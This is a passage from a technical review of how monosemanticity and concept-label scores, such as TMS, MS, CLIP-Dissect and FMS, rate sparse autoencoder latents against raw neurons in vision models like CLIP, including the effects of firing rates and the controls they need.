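This correction doesn't change the order of units under one encoder. Anisotropy is therefore mainly a problem when comparing MS values from different encoders, as Filus and Pokuciński do when they score each model's SAEs with the model itself as encoder. It hardly affects Pach and colleagues' main results, because they all use DINOv2, which gives random image pairs a similarity close to zero. Encoders can also differ in which images they represent as similar, and correcting the scale would not remove that difference.

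### The Tversky Monosemanticity Score

Filus and Pokuciński propose the Tversky Monosemanticity Score (TMS), which needs no outside encoder. It represents each image by the set of SAE latents that the image activates, and counts two images as similar if their sets overlap. The idea comes from the psychologist Amos Tversky, who modelled the similarity of two objects in terms of their shared and distinctive features.

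The calculation has three steps:

1. A latent counts as active on an image if its activation exceeds its mean activation on the training images. This gives a set *B*ₙ of active latents for each image.
2. The similarity of two images is the Tversky index of their sets:

$$\mathrm{TI}(B_n,B_m)=\frac{|B_n\cap B_m|}{|B_n\cap B_m|+\alpha|B_n\setminus B_m|+\beta|B_m\setminus B_n|}$$

3. The TMS of latent *k* is the average similarity of pairs of images on which *k* is active, estimated from at most 1,000 random pairs.

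Filus and Pokuciński set α and β to 1, which turns the index into IoU for sets of latents. If two parrot photographs each activate 10 latents and share 4 of them, their similarity is 4/16, or 0.25. Using 1,000 pairs is precise enough, since the average TMS for one SAE was 0.084 in each of ten repetitions.

TMS relies on a concept usually appearing in a typical context. A latent for bird wings often fires with latents for beaks and feathers, so the images that activate it have similar sets of active latents. Images that activate a latent mixing islands with musical instruments will have less in common. TMS therefore measures shared context as much as a shared concept, and a latent for stripes, which appear in many contexts, would also score poorly.

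TMS uses the SAE itself in place of an outside encoder. If many of the SAE's latents are polysemantic, the sets of active latents describe the images poorly, and each latent's score is affected by the other latents' errors. Filus and Pokuciński suggest guarding against meaningless co-activation by also checking how much the embeddings of the activating images vary, which again requires an outside encoder.

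The scale of TMS also depends on the SAE. Latent *k* belongs to both sets in every pair by definition. If each image activates *K* latents, two images that share only *k* have a similarity of 1/(2*K* − 1), which is 0.053 for *K* = 10 and 0.008 for *K* = 64. The threshold in step 1 makes the sets smaller and raises these values. Filus and Pokuciński report that TopK SAEs with *K* = 10 have much higher TMS than those with larger *K*, and some of this difference follows from this formula.

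For the same reason, TMS is unsuitable for comparing latents with raw CLIP neurons. About half of a model's raw neurons would exceed their mean on any given image. If they did so independently, two random images would both activate a quarter of the neurons and together activate three quarters, giving a similarity of 1/3. Uninformative neurons would then score about four times as high as the average latent in the SAE with a TMS of 0.084.

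### How far the two scores agree

Filus and Pokuciński trained 18 SAEs for each of the three models, with three values of *K*, three expansion factors, and both TopK and BatchTopK. Within each SAE, they calculated the rank correlation between the latents' TMS and MS, using the model itself as the encoder for MS. The table gives the range over the six SAEs in each group.

| Model | *K* = 10 | *K* = 32 | *K* = 64 |
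|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 0.50–0.88 | 0.78–0.93 | 0.77–0.89 |
| CLIP | 0.22–0.54 | 0.58–0.77 | 0.78–0.90 |
| BLIP2 | 0.62–0.81 | 0.68–0.79 | 0.75–0.82 |

They attribute the weaker and more variable correlations for CLIP to its anisotropy. This is hard to reconcile with the last column, where *K* is 64. CLIP's embeddings are just as anisotropic there, yet the correlations are as high as for DINOv3. If anisotropy inflated all similarities uniformly, it also would not change a rank correlation.

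Their second comparison is also evidence against anisotropy as the cause of the disagreement between TMS and MS. They correlated TMS with the variance of the embeddings of a latent's activating images, which should be low for a coherent latent. For CLIP, TMS correlates more strongly with this variance than with MS in all 18 SAEs, for example −0.79 compared with 0.53 in a TopK SAE with *K* = 10. Both comparisons use the same anisotropic CLIP embeddings. The main difference is that the variance counts all activating images equally, as TMS does, while MS gives more weight to strong activations. This weighting may therefore explain much of the disagreement.

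Filus and Pokuciński describe the variance as an independent check. But for embeddings of length one, the variance within a set of images is one minus their average similarity (counting each image's similarity to itself), which is close to one minus an unweighted MS. The agreement confirms that TMS and embedding-based scores measure related things, but it doesn't show which is right when they differ. The paper's evidence on that point is a small set of example latents. TMS is clearly better in one case from DINOv3, where a latent with a mixture of animals, textures, boats and food has a TMS of only 0.05 but an MS of about 0.3, higher than the MS of a latent with just islands and musical instruments.

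Human ratings would be a stronger test, but the benchmark from Pach and colleagues is not enough by itself, because its activation file covers only the rated units and computing TMS requires the activations of every latent in the SAE.

### Do coherent latents have focused effects?

A latent can activate on similar images and still have no distinct effect on what a model does. Pach and colleagues tested for such effects by steering LLaVA, a language model that receives its visual input from CLIP. They inserted an SAE between the two and set one latent to a fixed value. When they raised a "pencil" latent, LLaVA answered a request for a love poem with a poem about pencils.

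One study compared 100 latents with a standard method that adds the difference between average activations with and without a concept. A language model judged the outputs.

| Result | SAE latents | Difference of averages |
|---|---|---|
| Added concept appears | 48.7% | 53.1% |
| Concept appears and the answer still fits the request | 42.4% | 35.8% |
| Removed concept disappears | 64.4% | 64.0% |
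| Concept disappears and unrelated content remains | 52.5% | 33.3% |

The latents change a concept about as often as the other method, but disturb the rest of the answer less. These averages do not show whether latents with a higher MS steer better. Pach and colleagues acknowledge that a high MS does not guarantee a precise effect. For example, a latent whose activating images show golden retrievers can make LLaVA talk about dogs of any kind. The researchers suggest the language model may distinguish breeds less finely than the SAE does.

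Filus and Pokuciński compared the scores with the results of a concept-deletion test. For each SAE, they trained a linear classifier to recognise the 100 Mini-ImageNet classes from the latents. They then set the *N* latents with the largest classifier weights for a class to zero and measured how much accuracy on that class fell. If an SAE represents each class with a few focused latents, a small *N* should cause a large drop. For each model, the table gives the correlation across its 18 SAEs between the drop and the SAE's average score.

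| Model | *N* = 1: TMS / MS | *N* = 4: TMS / MS | *N* = 32: TMS / MS |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 0.84 / 0.88 | 0.88 / 0.89 | 0.87 / 0.92 |
| CLIP | 0.78 / 0.72 | 0.86 / 0.65 | 0.16 / 0.00 |
| BLIP2 | 0.72 / 0.82 | 0.62 / 0.75 | 0.73 / 0.58 |

Both scores predict the effect of deletion well in most cases. TMS predicts it better for CLIP, the most anisotropic encoder, while MS predicts it better for DINOv3 and, up to *N* = 8, for BLIP2. With 18 SAEs per model, a correlation of 0.78 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.5 to 0.9, so many of these differences may be due to chance. For CLIP, the correlations at *N* = 16 and *N* = 32 are not significant. Filus and Pokuciński attribute this partly to the weak classifiers for *K* = 10, whose accuracy before any deletion was only 56% to 72%.

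The SAEs in this test differ in *K*, which could produce the correlation even if monosemanticity had no effect. When only ten latents describe an image, deleting one removes a larger share of the evidence for the image's class than when 64 do. A small *K* also raises TMS because the sets are smaller, and it raised MS in Pach and colleagues' experiment with different values of *K*. Separating these influences would require comparing SAEs with the same *K*, or deleting high-scoring and low-scoring latents within a single SAE.

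## CLIP neurons and sparse autoencoder latents under concept-label scores

To test directly whether SAE latents are easier to name than raw CLIP neurons, one could run Network Dissection or CLIP-Dissect on both, using the same CLIP layer, images and concept set. Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024) come closest in *Discover-then-Name*. They asked people to rate both kinds of unit, but they used CLIP-Dissect to name only the raw neurons and a different method to name the latents.

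Other evidence is less direct. Filus and Pokuciński predict image classes from all of a layer's neurons or latents together, so they do not score individual units against classes. Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, name individual latents, and Qin and colleagues name the features of a CLIP model they trained to be sparse. None of these four papers runs Network Dissection or CLIP-Dissect on both kinds of unit. The table lists their tests from most to least direct.

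| Test | CLIP layer | Units | Images | Concept set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human ratings of names | ResNet-50 output | 15 of 8,192 latents, 9 of 1,024 raw neurons | ImageNet, Places365, CC3M | 20,000 common words |
| Class prediction | ViT-B/32, CLS token | All latents together, all raw neurons together | Mini-ImageNet | 100 classes |
| Attribute matching | ResNet-50 output | Groups of latents | SUN Attributes | 102 attributes |
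| Names from decoder vectors | ViT-L/14 and ViT-B/16 outputs | 4,096 to 24,576 latents | None | A vocabulary |
| Names from word activations | Output of a sparse ViT-L/14 | 55,296 features | 80,000 from MetaCLIP | 98,619 words |

### Human ratings of names

Rao and colleagues trained an SAE with an expansion factor of 8 on the output vectors of CLIP's ResNet-50 model, using the captioned web images of CC3M. Because the SAE reconstructs CLIP's output, each latent's direction in the reconstruction, its decoder vector *p*, lies in the same space as CLIP's text vectors. The latent's name is the word *v* whose text vector *T*(*v*) is closest to it:

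$$\text{name}=\arg\max_v\ \cos\big(p,\,T(v)\big)$$

This method uses no images, whereas CLIP-Dissect uses a unit's most activating images to choose its name. The latents and raw neurons in the study therefore differ in both the kind of unit and how it was named.

Rao and colleagues ranked the latents and the raw neurons separately by how well their names fitted. They drew five latents at random from the best 2,000, five from the middle 4,192 and five from the worst 2,000. For the raw neurons, they drew three from the best 250, three from the middle and three from the worst 250. (They give the size of the middle group as 724, but it would have to be 524 for the total to be 1,024.) For each unit, 22 participants saw its name and a grid of twelve images, the top four from each of three datasets. The participants rated from 1 to 5 whether the images shared an understandable concept and whether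 the name described it.

The latents were rated more consistent than the neurons, and their names were generally more accurate. For both kinds of unit, those with worse-fitting names were rated less consistent. The best group contained about 24% of the units in each case, so the sampling did not put the narrower layer at a disadvantage.

However, the comparison covers only 24 units. More participants would make each unit's rating more precise, but nine neurons would still be a small sample of the 1,024. If 50% of raw neurons and 70% of latents had accurate names, a study would need about 90 units of each kind to detect the difference reliably. Participants also saw the name while judging the images. A good name can make a pattern easier to notice and a bad one can hide it, so the naming method may have affected the consistency ratings.

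Naming both kinds of unit in both ways would separate these influences. CLIP-Dissect can name latents unchanged. To use the other method on a raw neuron, one can treat the neuron as a direction with a 1 in its own coordinate and zeros elsewhere. Its cosine similarity with a word is then that coordinate of the word's unit-length text vector. With 1,024 coordinates, a typical value is about 1/32, or 0.03.

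The closest of 20,000 words will always have a higher similarity than a typical word. If the words pointed in independent directions, a random direction would have a similarity of about 0.13 with its closest word. Real text vectors are not independent, so the chance level has to be measured, but the name given to a decoder direction should at least have a higher similarity than the names given to random directions.

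The vocabulary also affects the ratings. Two latents were both named "bridges", although one responded to arch bridges and the other to suspension bridges. When Rao and colleagues added these two phrases to the vocabulary, each latent got the right one. When they removed "bridges" instead, the latents were renamed "prague" and "lisbon", after cities with a well-known arch bridge and suspension bridge respectively. A rater could reasonably reject "lisbon" even though the latent had not changed.

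### Attributes and classes

Rao and colleagues also tested the latents against human annotations, using scene photographs labelled with 102 attributes. They used the attributes as the vocabulary, discarded latents whose decoder vectors were far from every attribute, and merged latents with the same name. Each merged group takes the activation of its most active member, and a threshold chosen on separate images converts that activation into a yes-or-no prediction of whether the attribute is present.

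The score is the Jaccard index, or IoU, computed here for each image between its predicted and actual attributes. If an image has ten attributes and the latents predict ten, three of them correctly, the index is 3/17, or about 18%. The latents averaged 18.3% over all images. Comparing each image directly with each attribute through CLIP's text encoder gave 22.0%, and an earlier method by Panousis and colleagues reached 15.7% in a similar setting.

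The names therefore carry information about the images, though less than CLIP's own similarities do. The test doesn't show how accurate single latents are, because a group can detect an attribute well if each latent covers a different part of it, and a latent that covers only a small part would have low recall on its own.

Filus and Pokuciński compare latents with raw neurons, but for entire layers. The classifiers from their deletion test predict the 100 Mini-ImageNet classes from the latents, and another classifier predicts the same classes from CLIP's raw features. The table gives the accuracies before any deletion, grouped by *K*, the number of active latents per image.

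| Input to the classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Raw CLIP features | 89.8% |
| SAE latents, *K* = 64 | 86.8–88.2% |
| SAE latents, *K* = 32 | 84.6–86.9% |
| SAE latents, *K* = 10 | 56.5–72.1% |

The raw features were also better than every SAE for DINOv3 and BLIP2. Rao and colleagues found a smaller loss. With ResNet-50, their classifier on latents reached 72.9% on ImageNet, compared with 73.3% for one on CLIP's own features. This may be partly because their SAEs were trained on many more images.

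These accuracies are not evidence that raw neurons are easier to interpret, because a linear classifier can combine all the coordinates. Rotating the layer would not change the classifier's best possible accuracy, but in AlexNet a rotation removed most of the concept detectors. A more relevant test would allow the classifier only one unit per class.

Rao and colleagues also showed that a latent's name gives some information about its function. They trained a classifier to distinguish land birds from water birds, using photographs in which land birds always appeared on land and water birds on water. The classifier used five latents per class, with names such as "sparrow", "gull", "forest" and "beach". They then either kept only the latents with bird names or removed only those.

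| Latents used | All test images | Land birds on water | Water birds on land |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 82.8% | 71.3% | 57.5% |
| Only those with bird names | 89.4% | 86.6% | 71.3% |
| Only the others | 60.8% | 28.5% | 28.8% |

Without the bird latents, accuracy on birds in an unusual setting falls well below the chance level of 50%, as it should if the remaining latents detect backgrounds. The experiment covers ten latents that a classifier had already selected as useful, and no raw neurons. The names can still be imprecise, since one latent named "plane" also responds to an airport terminal.

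### Named latents without a baseline

Zaigrajew and colleagues trained Matryoshka SAEs on CLIP's output with expansion factors of 8, 16 and 32, and named latents by comparing decoder vectors with words. They report over 120 interpretable concepts, which they verified in both images and text. Their narrowest SAE has 4,096 latents, so 120 is at most about 3% of the latents in any one SAE.

The count depends on the vocabulary and on how strictly a name has to fit, so the other 97% may still be interpretable, and the count can't serve as a success rate. A comparison with raw neurons would have to apply the same rule to them and correct for their smaller number.

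Qin and colleagues trained CLIP itself to produce sparse outputs. They added a ReLU after the last layer and made the output 72 times as wide. The resulting features are similar enough to SAE latents to be useful for comparison. Since images and words activate the same features, the words that activate a feature most strongly can serve as its name.

Qin and colleagues found that the top words and top images corresponded closely for most features. In one of their examples, a feature responds to images of British currency, buildings and food, and its top words are mostly city names. The words and images are clearly related, but a city name would be too narrow a label. Their main interpretability score, Clarity, does not use words.

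Qin and colleagues also tested whether the words identify features with the expected effects. They connected the sparse CLIP model to a language model and asked it to name the main subject of each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. For each image, they switched off the features that the name of the correct class activated most, and raised the features for another class chosen at random. The answers moved away from the correct class and towards the other one. Raising many features strongly also made the answers abnormally long, so they recommend changing only one or two. As in the experiment with birds, they report no comparison with raw neurons.

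### Two label-based measures from language models

Two other measures use concept labels to score monosemanticity. Filus and Pokuciński list both as predecessors of their Tversky score but do not apply them to CLIP. The papers that introduced these measures test language models.

Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, measure how much a unit's activations differ between concepts. Let *f*ᵢ be the distribution of the unit's activation on inputs with concept *i*, and let *M* be the average of the *k* distributions. With *H* for entropy in bits, the score is the normalized Jensen-Shannon distance:

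$$D=\sqrt{\frac{H(M)-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}H(f_i)}{\log_2 k}}$$

*D* is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. A layer's score is the average over its units. The table gives the results for the language model Gemma-2-2B and two SAEs trained on it.

| Units | Parts of speech | News topics | Emotions | Encyclopedia topics | Named entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw neurons | 0.343 | 0.366 | 0.322 | 0.405 | 0.308 |
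| SAE, about 16,000 latents | 0.539 | 0.650 | 0.431 | 0.621 | 0.581 |
| SAE, about 65,000 latents | 0.600 | 0.709 | 0.446 | 0.680 | 0.621 |

The latents score higher than the CLIP neurons on all five datasets, and the wider SAE scores higher than the narrower one. The scores are averages over all units, so the wider SAE's advantage doesn't come just from having more chances to contain a high-scoring latent.

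A sparse autoencoder latent may also gain from a rule used by Fereidouni and colleagues, who set the score to 1 whenever all of a unit's activations belong to one concept. Suppose four concepts are equally common, and a latent fires on 10% of the inputs with one of them and on nothing else. If "activations" means values above zero, the rule gives this latent the maximum score, although it doesn't fire on 90% of the inputs with its concept. If the formula included the zeros, the score would be only about 0.16.

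A latent can also score well under this rule by chance. One that fires on only two inputs has a one in four chance of firing on the same concept both times. The wider SAE has 93 active latents per input out of about 65,000, an average firing rate of 0.14%, so part of its lead may come from latents with few activations.

The distance also differs from the usual meaning of monosemanticity. A unit that activates at 1 for sports news, 2 for business, 3 for politics and 4 for science would score 1, because the four distributions do not overlap. Fereidouni and colleagues argue that such a unit may still count as monosemantic, but under the definition used for CLIP-Dissect and Network Dissection, it responds to all four topics.

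Their tests of concept removal partly support the scores. Their own method, which weakens only the activations typical of a concept, was more precise on SAE latents than on raw neurons in 38 of 40 comparisons. An earlier method, which weakens units according to their AUC, was more precise on latents in all 40. Switching off whole units was more precise on latents in only 19 of 40, about what chance would give.

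The Feature Monosemanticity Score (FMS), from Härle, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity*, starts from a concept and asks whether one unit is enough to detect it. A decision tree classifies inputs by whether they contain the concept. Three quantities go into the score:

- acc₀ is the accuracy of the best single unit.
- acc₁ is the accuracy of the best remaining unit after removing the best one.
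- cumᵢ is the accuracy of a tree that may use *i* additional units.

$$\mathrm{local}=2(\mathrm{acc}_0-\mathrm{acc}_1),\qquad \mathrm{global}=1-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\mathrm{cum}_i-\mathrm{acc}_0)$$

$$\mathrm{FMS}=\mathrm{acc}_0\cdot\frac{\mathrm{local}+\mathrm{global}}{2}$$

The local part is high if no other unit can replace the best one. The global part is high if adding more units brings little improvement. In an example with a published SAE for the language model Llama-3, the best latent has an accuracy of 0.75, the local part is 0.10 and the global part is 0.79. Härle and colleagues give the FMS as 0.34.

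That figure is hard to interpret without knowing the lowest realistic value. If no unit did better than guessing, acc₀ would be 0.5, the local part 0 and the global part 1, so the FMS would be 0.25. If an SAE had two identical latents that both detected the concept perfectly, the local part would again be 0 and the FMS would be 0.5. FMS therefore measures how a layer stores a concept, so a perfectly selective latent can get a middling score because it has a duplicate.

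This affects comparisons between SAEs of different widths. A wide SAE may represent dogs with one latent per breed. Each latent could detect its breed very well, but the best one would miss most dogs and adding others would improve detection a lot, so the FMS for "dog" would be low. Härle and colleagues intend their definition to be this strict. They also trained SAEs using labels to assign one latent to each chosen concept, and these had much higher FMS than ordinary SAEs.

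FMS applies to any set of units, and the tree fits a threshold for each of them. One could therefore use image labels to calculate it for raw CLIP neurons and SAE latents, without first deciding when a dense neuron counts as active.

### How rarely a latent fires

Network Dissection and CLIP-Dissect both use a fixed amount of each unit's activity. This suits dense units but causes problems for latents that fire very rarely.

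The table applies the average firing rates of SAEs with 20 active latents per image, such as those in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, to the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. Its values come from the definitions of the scores, not from an experiment. Individual latents can fire much more or less often than average.

| Latents | Average firing rate | Images that activate the average latent | Threshold for the top 0.5% | Share of SoftWPMI's weight on silent images |
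|---|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 2.6% | 1,302 | Above zero | 0% |
| 3,072 | 0.65% | 326 | Above zero | 0% |
| 12,288 | 0.16% | 81 | Zero | 7% |
| 49,152 | 0.04% | 20 | Zero | 50% |

With 20 latents active at a time, the average firing rate drops below 0.5% once an SAE has more than 4,000 latents. Network Dissection's threshold for the top 0.5% of activations then falls to zero.

When a latent's threshold is zero, its score depends on whether the implementation includes pixels exactly at the threshold in the mask. Bau and colleagues' definition includes them. Because a latent is never negative, the mask then covers every pixel of every image, and its IoU with a concept equals the concept's share of the pixels, whatever the latent responds to. Any concept that covers more than 4% of the pixels would pass as detected, and every affected latent would get the same label. If an implementation instead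 requires the activation to exceed the threshold, the mask contains only the pixels where the latent fires.

If a latent fires on only 20 of SoftWPMI's 100 images, the other 80 are tied at zero, and which images fill those 80 places depends on the sorting procedure. These 80 have lower ranks and therefore lower weights, but together they account for half of the total weight.

The unit in the earlier example had a score of about 0.8 for "dog". If only 20 of its 100 images activated it and the rest were unrelated, its score would be about 0.4. A latent that fired on three dogs and nothing else would score about 0.1, below the cut-off of 0.16. By this calculation, even a perfectly labelled latent needs about five activating images to pass.

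Neither published definition corrects for this. A larger probing set solves the problem for SoftWPMI, because the same firing rate gives more activating images. In an SAE with 12,288 latents, the average latent fires on roughly 2,100 of the about 1.3 million images in the ImageNet training set. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* reports that only 10 latents in such an SAE had fewer than 16 activating training images. A larger set doesn't help Network Dissection, because its threshold depends on the share of positions, not their number.

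Studies that use other scores handle rare latents in different ways. Qin and colleagues exclude features with fewer than two activating images, while the score used by Fereidouni and colleagues can give such units its maximum value. Rao and colleagues avoid the problem by naming latents from the decoder instead of the activations.

The problem also depends on the kind of SAE. In the Matryoshka SAEs of Zaigrajew and colleagues, at an expansion factor of 8, between 75% and 83% of activations are zero, so the average latent fires on about a fifth of all images. Under both scores, these latents would behave much like raw neurons. Firing rates can vary even for one of these SAEs, because it can run with or without a limit on the number of active latents.

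### Firing rate and the breadth of the concept

Even with the thresholds corrected, the firing rate limits how well a unit can match a concept, because IoU cannot exceed the size of the smaller set divided by that of the larger. The ImageNet validation set has 50 images per class and 118 dog classes, or 5,900 dog images. The table shows the limits for units with average firing rates, and for a raw neuron that counts as active on its top 0.5% of images.

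| Unit | Active images | Highest IoU with one class | Highest IoU with "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw neuron, top 0.5% | 250 | 0.20 | 0.042 |
| Latent, SAE with 768 | 1,302 | 0.038 | 0.22 |
| Latent, SAE with 12,288 | 81 | 0.62 | 0.014 |
| Latent, SAE with 49,152 | 20 | 0.40 | 0.003 |

An SAE with 12,288 latents scores much higher than raw neurons when the concepts are class names, but lower when they are broad categories. Raw neurons do not outscore the SAE with 768 latents on broad categories. An experimenter could therefore reverse the result for the larger SAE just by choosing different concepts. This is another reason to include concepts of many sizes and to report precision and recall separately.

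### Negative values

Suppose a raw CLIP neuron has its highest values on photographs of snow and its lowest, strongly negative values on photographs of fire. Network Dissection and CLIP-Dissect would label the neuron "snow". Nine raw neurons in Rao and colleagues' study were judged only by their highest values, because CLIP-Dissect and the grids of top images both leave out strongly negative values.

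Scoring each neuron twice, once with max(*a*, 0) and once with max(−*a*, 0), solves this by giving the two ends separate labels. Using the absolute value instead would merge snow and fire into one artificially polysemantic unit.

The dividing point between the two ends is less clear. In a ReLU network, zero means the unit is off, but a raw CLIP neuron may average 3 and vary between 2 and 4. Splitting its values at zero would then leave the low end empty. Subtracting the neuron's average first would avoid this.

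Splitting each neuron into two ends also doubles the number of units. A layer with 768 neurons has 1,536 ends, so an SAE with an expansion factor of 2 matches that number more closely than one with a factor of 1.

### The advantage of a wide layer

As with the highest MonoSemanticity scores, reporting only the best units favours a wider layer even if its units are no better on average. Suppose the scores in two layers follow the same bell curve. The best of 768 units will typically be about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 49,152 about 4.2. Counting the units above a cut-off, or the different concepts a layer detects, also favours the wider layer.

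An SAE's width can be a benefit because more latents can cover more concepts. Someone who wants to control what a model says about pencils needs only one good latent. But covering more concepts doesn't mean that a typical latent is more selective than a typical neuron.

SoftWPMI's prior can work in the opposite direction, since a wide SAE with many latents for dogs could lose points for their similarity.

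### Activations for images and patches

Network Dissection needs an activation map, which CLIP's patch tokens provide but its output and CLS token do not. ViT-L/14 divides a 224 × 224 pixel image into 256 patches, and a raw neuron or a latent has a value at each patch. Network Dissection can enlarge this 16 × 16 grid and compare it with labelled regions, as it does for a convolutional channel.

The results would not be directly comparable with those for the CLS token. If 20 of 12,288 latents are active at each patch, a latent fires on average at 0.16% of patches, but the share of images on which it fires at least once depends on how those patches are distributed. That share is also 0.16% if the latent fires at all 256 patches of every image in which it is active, but about 34% if its active patches are scattered at random. A latent with this average rate could therefore appear very sparse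 or fairly dense in a score for whole images, depending on whether it responds to backgrounds or small details.

Enlarging the map causes another distortion. Bilinear interpolation spreads the positive values of a single active patch over an area four times its size, and with a threshold of zero, the mask would include all of this area. The mask would then be too large for a latent that marks a small object precisely, while a dense neuron with a high threshold would be less affected.

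Patches also exchange information inside a transformer, so a token at one position can carry information about an object elsewhere in the image. A latent may therefore detect the right object but fire outside its outline, and its IoU would then be low even though the concept is correct.

### Controls

Four controls would show how much of a difference between latents and raw neurons comes from SAE training.

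**Random directions.** This control scores random weighted sums of the raw neurons alongside the neurons themselves. If the two score about equally, CLIP's neurons match concepts no better than arbitrary directions do, and a higher score for SAE latents shows only that the latents are better than arbitrary directions. Bau and colleagues ran this control on AlexNet, and Godfrey and colleagues ran it on newer convolutional networks. For CLIP, the random directions should have the same firing rate as the latents.

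**Untrained SAEs.** An SAE with random weights can have the same width and number of active latents as a trained one. Each of its latents fires on the images that lie furthest in a random direction. CLIP places similar images close together, so some of these latents may still match a concept, especially with 20,000 words to choose from. Only the trained SAE's lead over this baseline is due to training. La Rosa and colleagues found that untrained networks receive lists of colours as labels, so a label by itself is not evidence of learning.

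Raw neurons can be made as sparse as SAE latents in two ways. The first is to set a separate threshold for each neuron so that it is active on 81 of 50,000 images, which is the average firing rate of a latent in an SAE with 12,288 latents. This removes the differences in the highest possible IoU. The second is to keep only the 20 largest activations in each image, which imitates the competition between latents in a TopK SAE. For this second method, the neurons should first be rescaled to the same average and spread, because otherwise those with the largest range would make up most of the 20.

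To compare equal numbers of units, one can draw 768 latents at random from the SAE, compare them with the 768 raw neurons, and repeat with other draws. Choosing the best 768 latents would restore the SAE's advantage from having more units. Another option is to use an SAE with an expansion factor of 1. Pach and colleagues include one in their MonoSemanticity results.

Rao and colleagues' user study samples both kinds of unit in the same proportions but doesn't include random directions, an untrained SAE or a sparse version of the raw neurons as controls. Qin and colleagues use the average similarity of images in the dataset as a baseline for Clarity. On ImageNet this baseline is 0.485, compared with Clarity scores of 0.519 and 0.521 for two published CLIP SAEs and 0.559 for the sparser of their own models. The baseline shows how much of each score is due to chance, since latents that fired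 on random images would score about 0.485. It doesn't separate the effect of training from that of selecting images far out in some direction, which an untrained SAE would also do.

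## Where the two kinds of score disagree

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) tried one of these controls on CLIP in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, comparing trained SAEs with an untrained SAE and with random activations. A score that matches latents to human annotations was clearly lower without training, but the average MonoSemanticity score (MS) hardly changed.

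The evaluation uses two image collections: CUB, which has bird photographs with 312 annotated attributes such as leg colour, and COCO, which has everyday scenes with 80 kinds of labelled object. The matching score is the highest F1 that any single latent reaches for an attribute, averaged over all attributes. A latent counts as active whenever its value is above zero. A second version of the score allows up to three latents per attribute and counts the group as active if any of them is active.

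This result is weaker evidence against MS than it seems. The matching score uses only the best latents for each attribute, so a few good latents can raise it, while the MS figure averages all latents. The SAEs also had 128 to 4,096 latents, and most of the SAEs had 32 active per image. With 128 latents, the average firing rate is 25%, and a latent that fires on a quarter of all images will have an MS close to that of random pairs even if it has learned something. Klotz and colleagues acknowledge that MS was not designed to rate a whole SAE. The Feature Monosemanticity Score, which uses labels, unlike MS, also failed to separate trained from untrained SAEs on CUB, although it succeeded on COCO.

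Averages over an SAE can't settle which score is right about selectivity. That requires looking at particular kinds of unit.

### Coherent images without a matching word

Rao and colleagues' latent for arch bridges was labelled "prague" because the word list did not include "bridges". A similarity-based score does not depend on the word list, so it is the better guide in this case.

Oikarinen and Weng measured how much the word list affects the labels. They labelled the same output units of a ResNet-50 with different lists, using the same ImageNet images each time, and compared each label with the true class name. The average similarity was 0.42 with 3,000 words, 0.47 with 10,000, 0.53 with 20,000 and 0.97 with the class names. A poor label is therefore weak evidence against a unit unless the list contains good candidates.

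Human annotations have the same limitation and take more work to extend. Klotz and colleagues suspect that some latents without a matching attribute represent backgrounds or simple visual patterns that the annotators never named.

However, a pattern with no concept label can also score badly on similarity. Mu and Andreas found a channel for vertical rails that responds to cradles, buses and fire escapes. An encoder that compares whole photographs would probably find these dissimilar, so the channel would do badly on both kinds of score. A person would have to look at the highlighted regions to see what the images share.

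### A few near-identical photographs

Suppose a latent fires only on two almost identical photographs of a koala, and the probing set has 50 koala photographs. Its MS is close to 1 and its precision for "koala" is 1, but its recall is 0.04 and its F1 is 0.08. The low F1 is the correct result here, because the latent misses 48 of the 50 koala photographs and is therefore a poor koala detector.

Near-duplicates like these may also explain the maximum MS of 1.00 at an expansion factor of 64 in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*. Results for smaller SAEs make this more plausible. In layer 11 of CLIP, the best latent of the Matryoshka SAE scores 1.00 at a factor of 8 but 0.89 at a factor of 16, while the average barely changes, from 0.05 to 0.04. If only the first SAE happened to isolate a pair of duplicates, that would explain the drop in the maximum better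 than a difference in how well the two SAEs separate concepts.

The user study doesn't help interpret these maxima, because all its SAEs had an expansion factor of 4, but a larger probing set would. A latent that fires on two of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images should fire on about 50 of the 1.3 million training images. If those 50 also look alike, the latent has a real but very narrow concept, such as close-ups of koalas, and its recall for "koala" is low only because the label is too broad. If they don't look alike, the MS of 1.00 arose because the two validation images happened to be similar.

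### Latents with holes

A latent can also respond to a single concept but cover only part of each region where that concept appears. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in SAEs trained on image patches from DINOv2. One latent may fire on some patches of a lawn while other latents fire on the patches in between.

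They trace this partly to the training objective, which computes the reconstruction error and sparsity penalty separately for each patch and adds them up. Shuffling an image's patches along with their codes leaves the total unchanged, so the objective gives no advantage to a latent that covers the whole lawn over one that covers scattered pieces of it.

Suppose a latent fires on 40 of every 100 grass patches and nowhere else. Its precision is perfect, but its IoU with "grass" is only 0.4. If it fires on at least one patch in every image that contains grass, it activates on the same images as a complete grass detector, so a score that uses one value per image may not reflect the patches it misses. The similarity-based score correctly reflects that the latent responds only to grass, and the
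IoU that it misses most of the grass. Reporting precision and recall separately would show both.

Mencattini and colleagues propose an SAE whose loss encourages neighbouring patches to have similar codes, with a second component for local details such as edges. On synthetic data with known concepts, it recovered the concepts better than ordinary SAEs in 288 of 300 settings. On DINOv2, its latents matched concepts better with all four kinds of SAE tested, but it reconstructed fine detail less well. Some latents may therefore have low overlap because of how researchers train SAEs, and adding words to the concept set would not fix that.

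### Broad concepts and the Matryoshka levels

The opposite disagreement, a high label score with low similarity, arises most simply when the concept is broad. A perfect detector for "animal" fires on whales, beetles and parrots. Its label is correct, but the images that activate it have little in common.

The formula for MS shows how large the effect is. Suppose a unit responds equally to *m* species, with many photographs of each. Two photographs of the same species have similarity *a*, and photographs of different species have similarity *b*. One pair in *m* shows the same species, so

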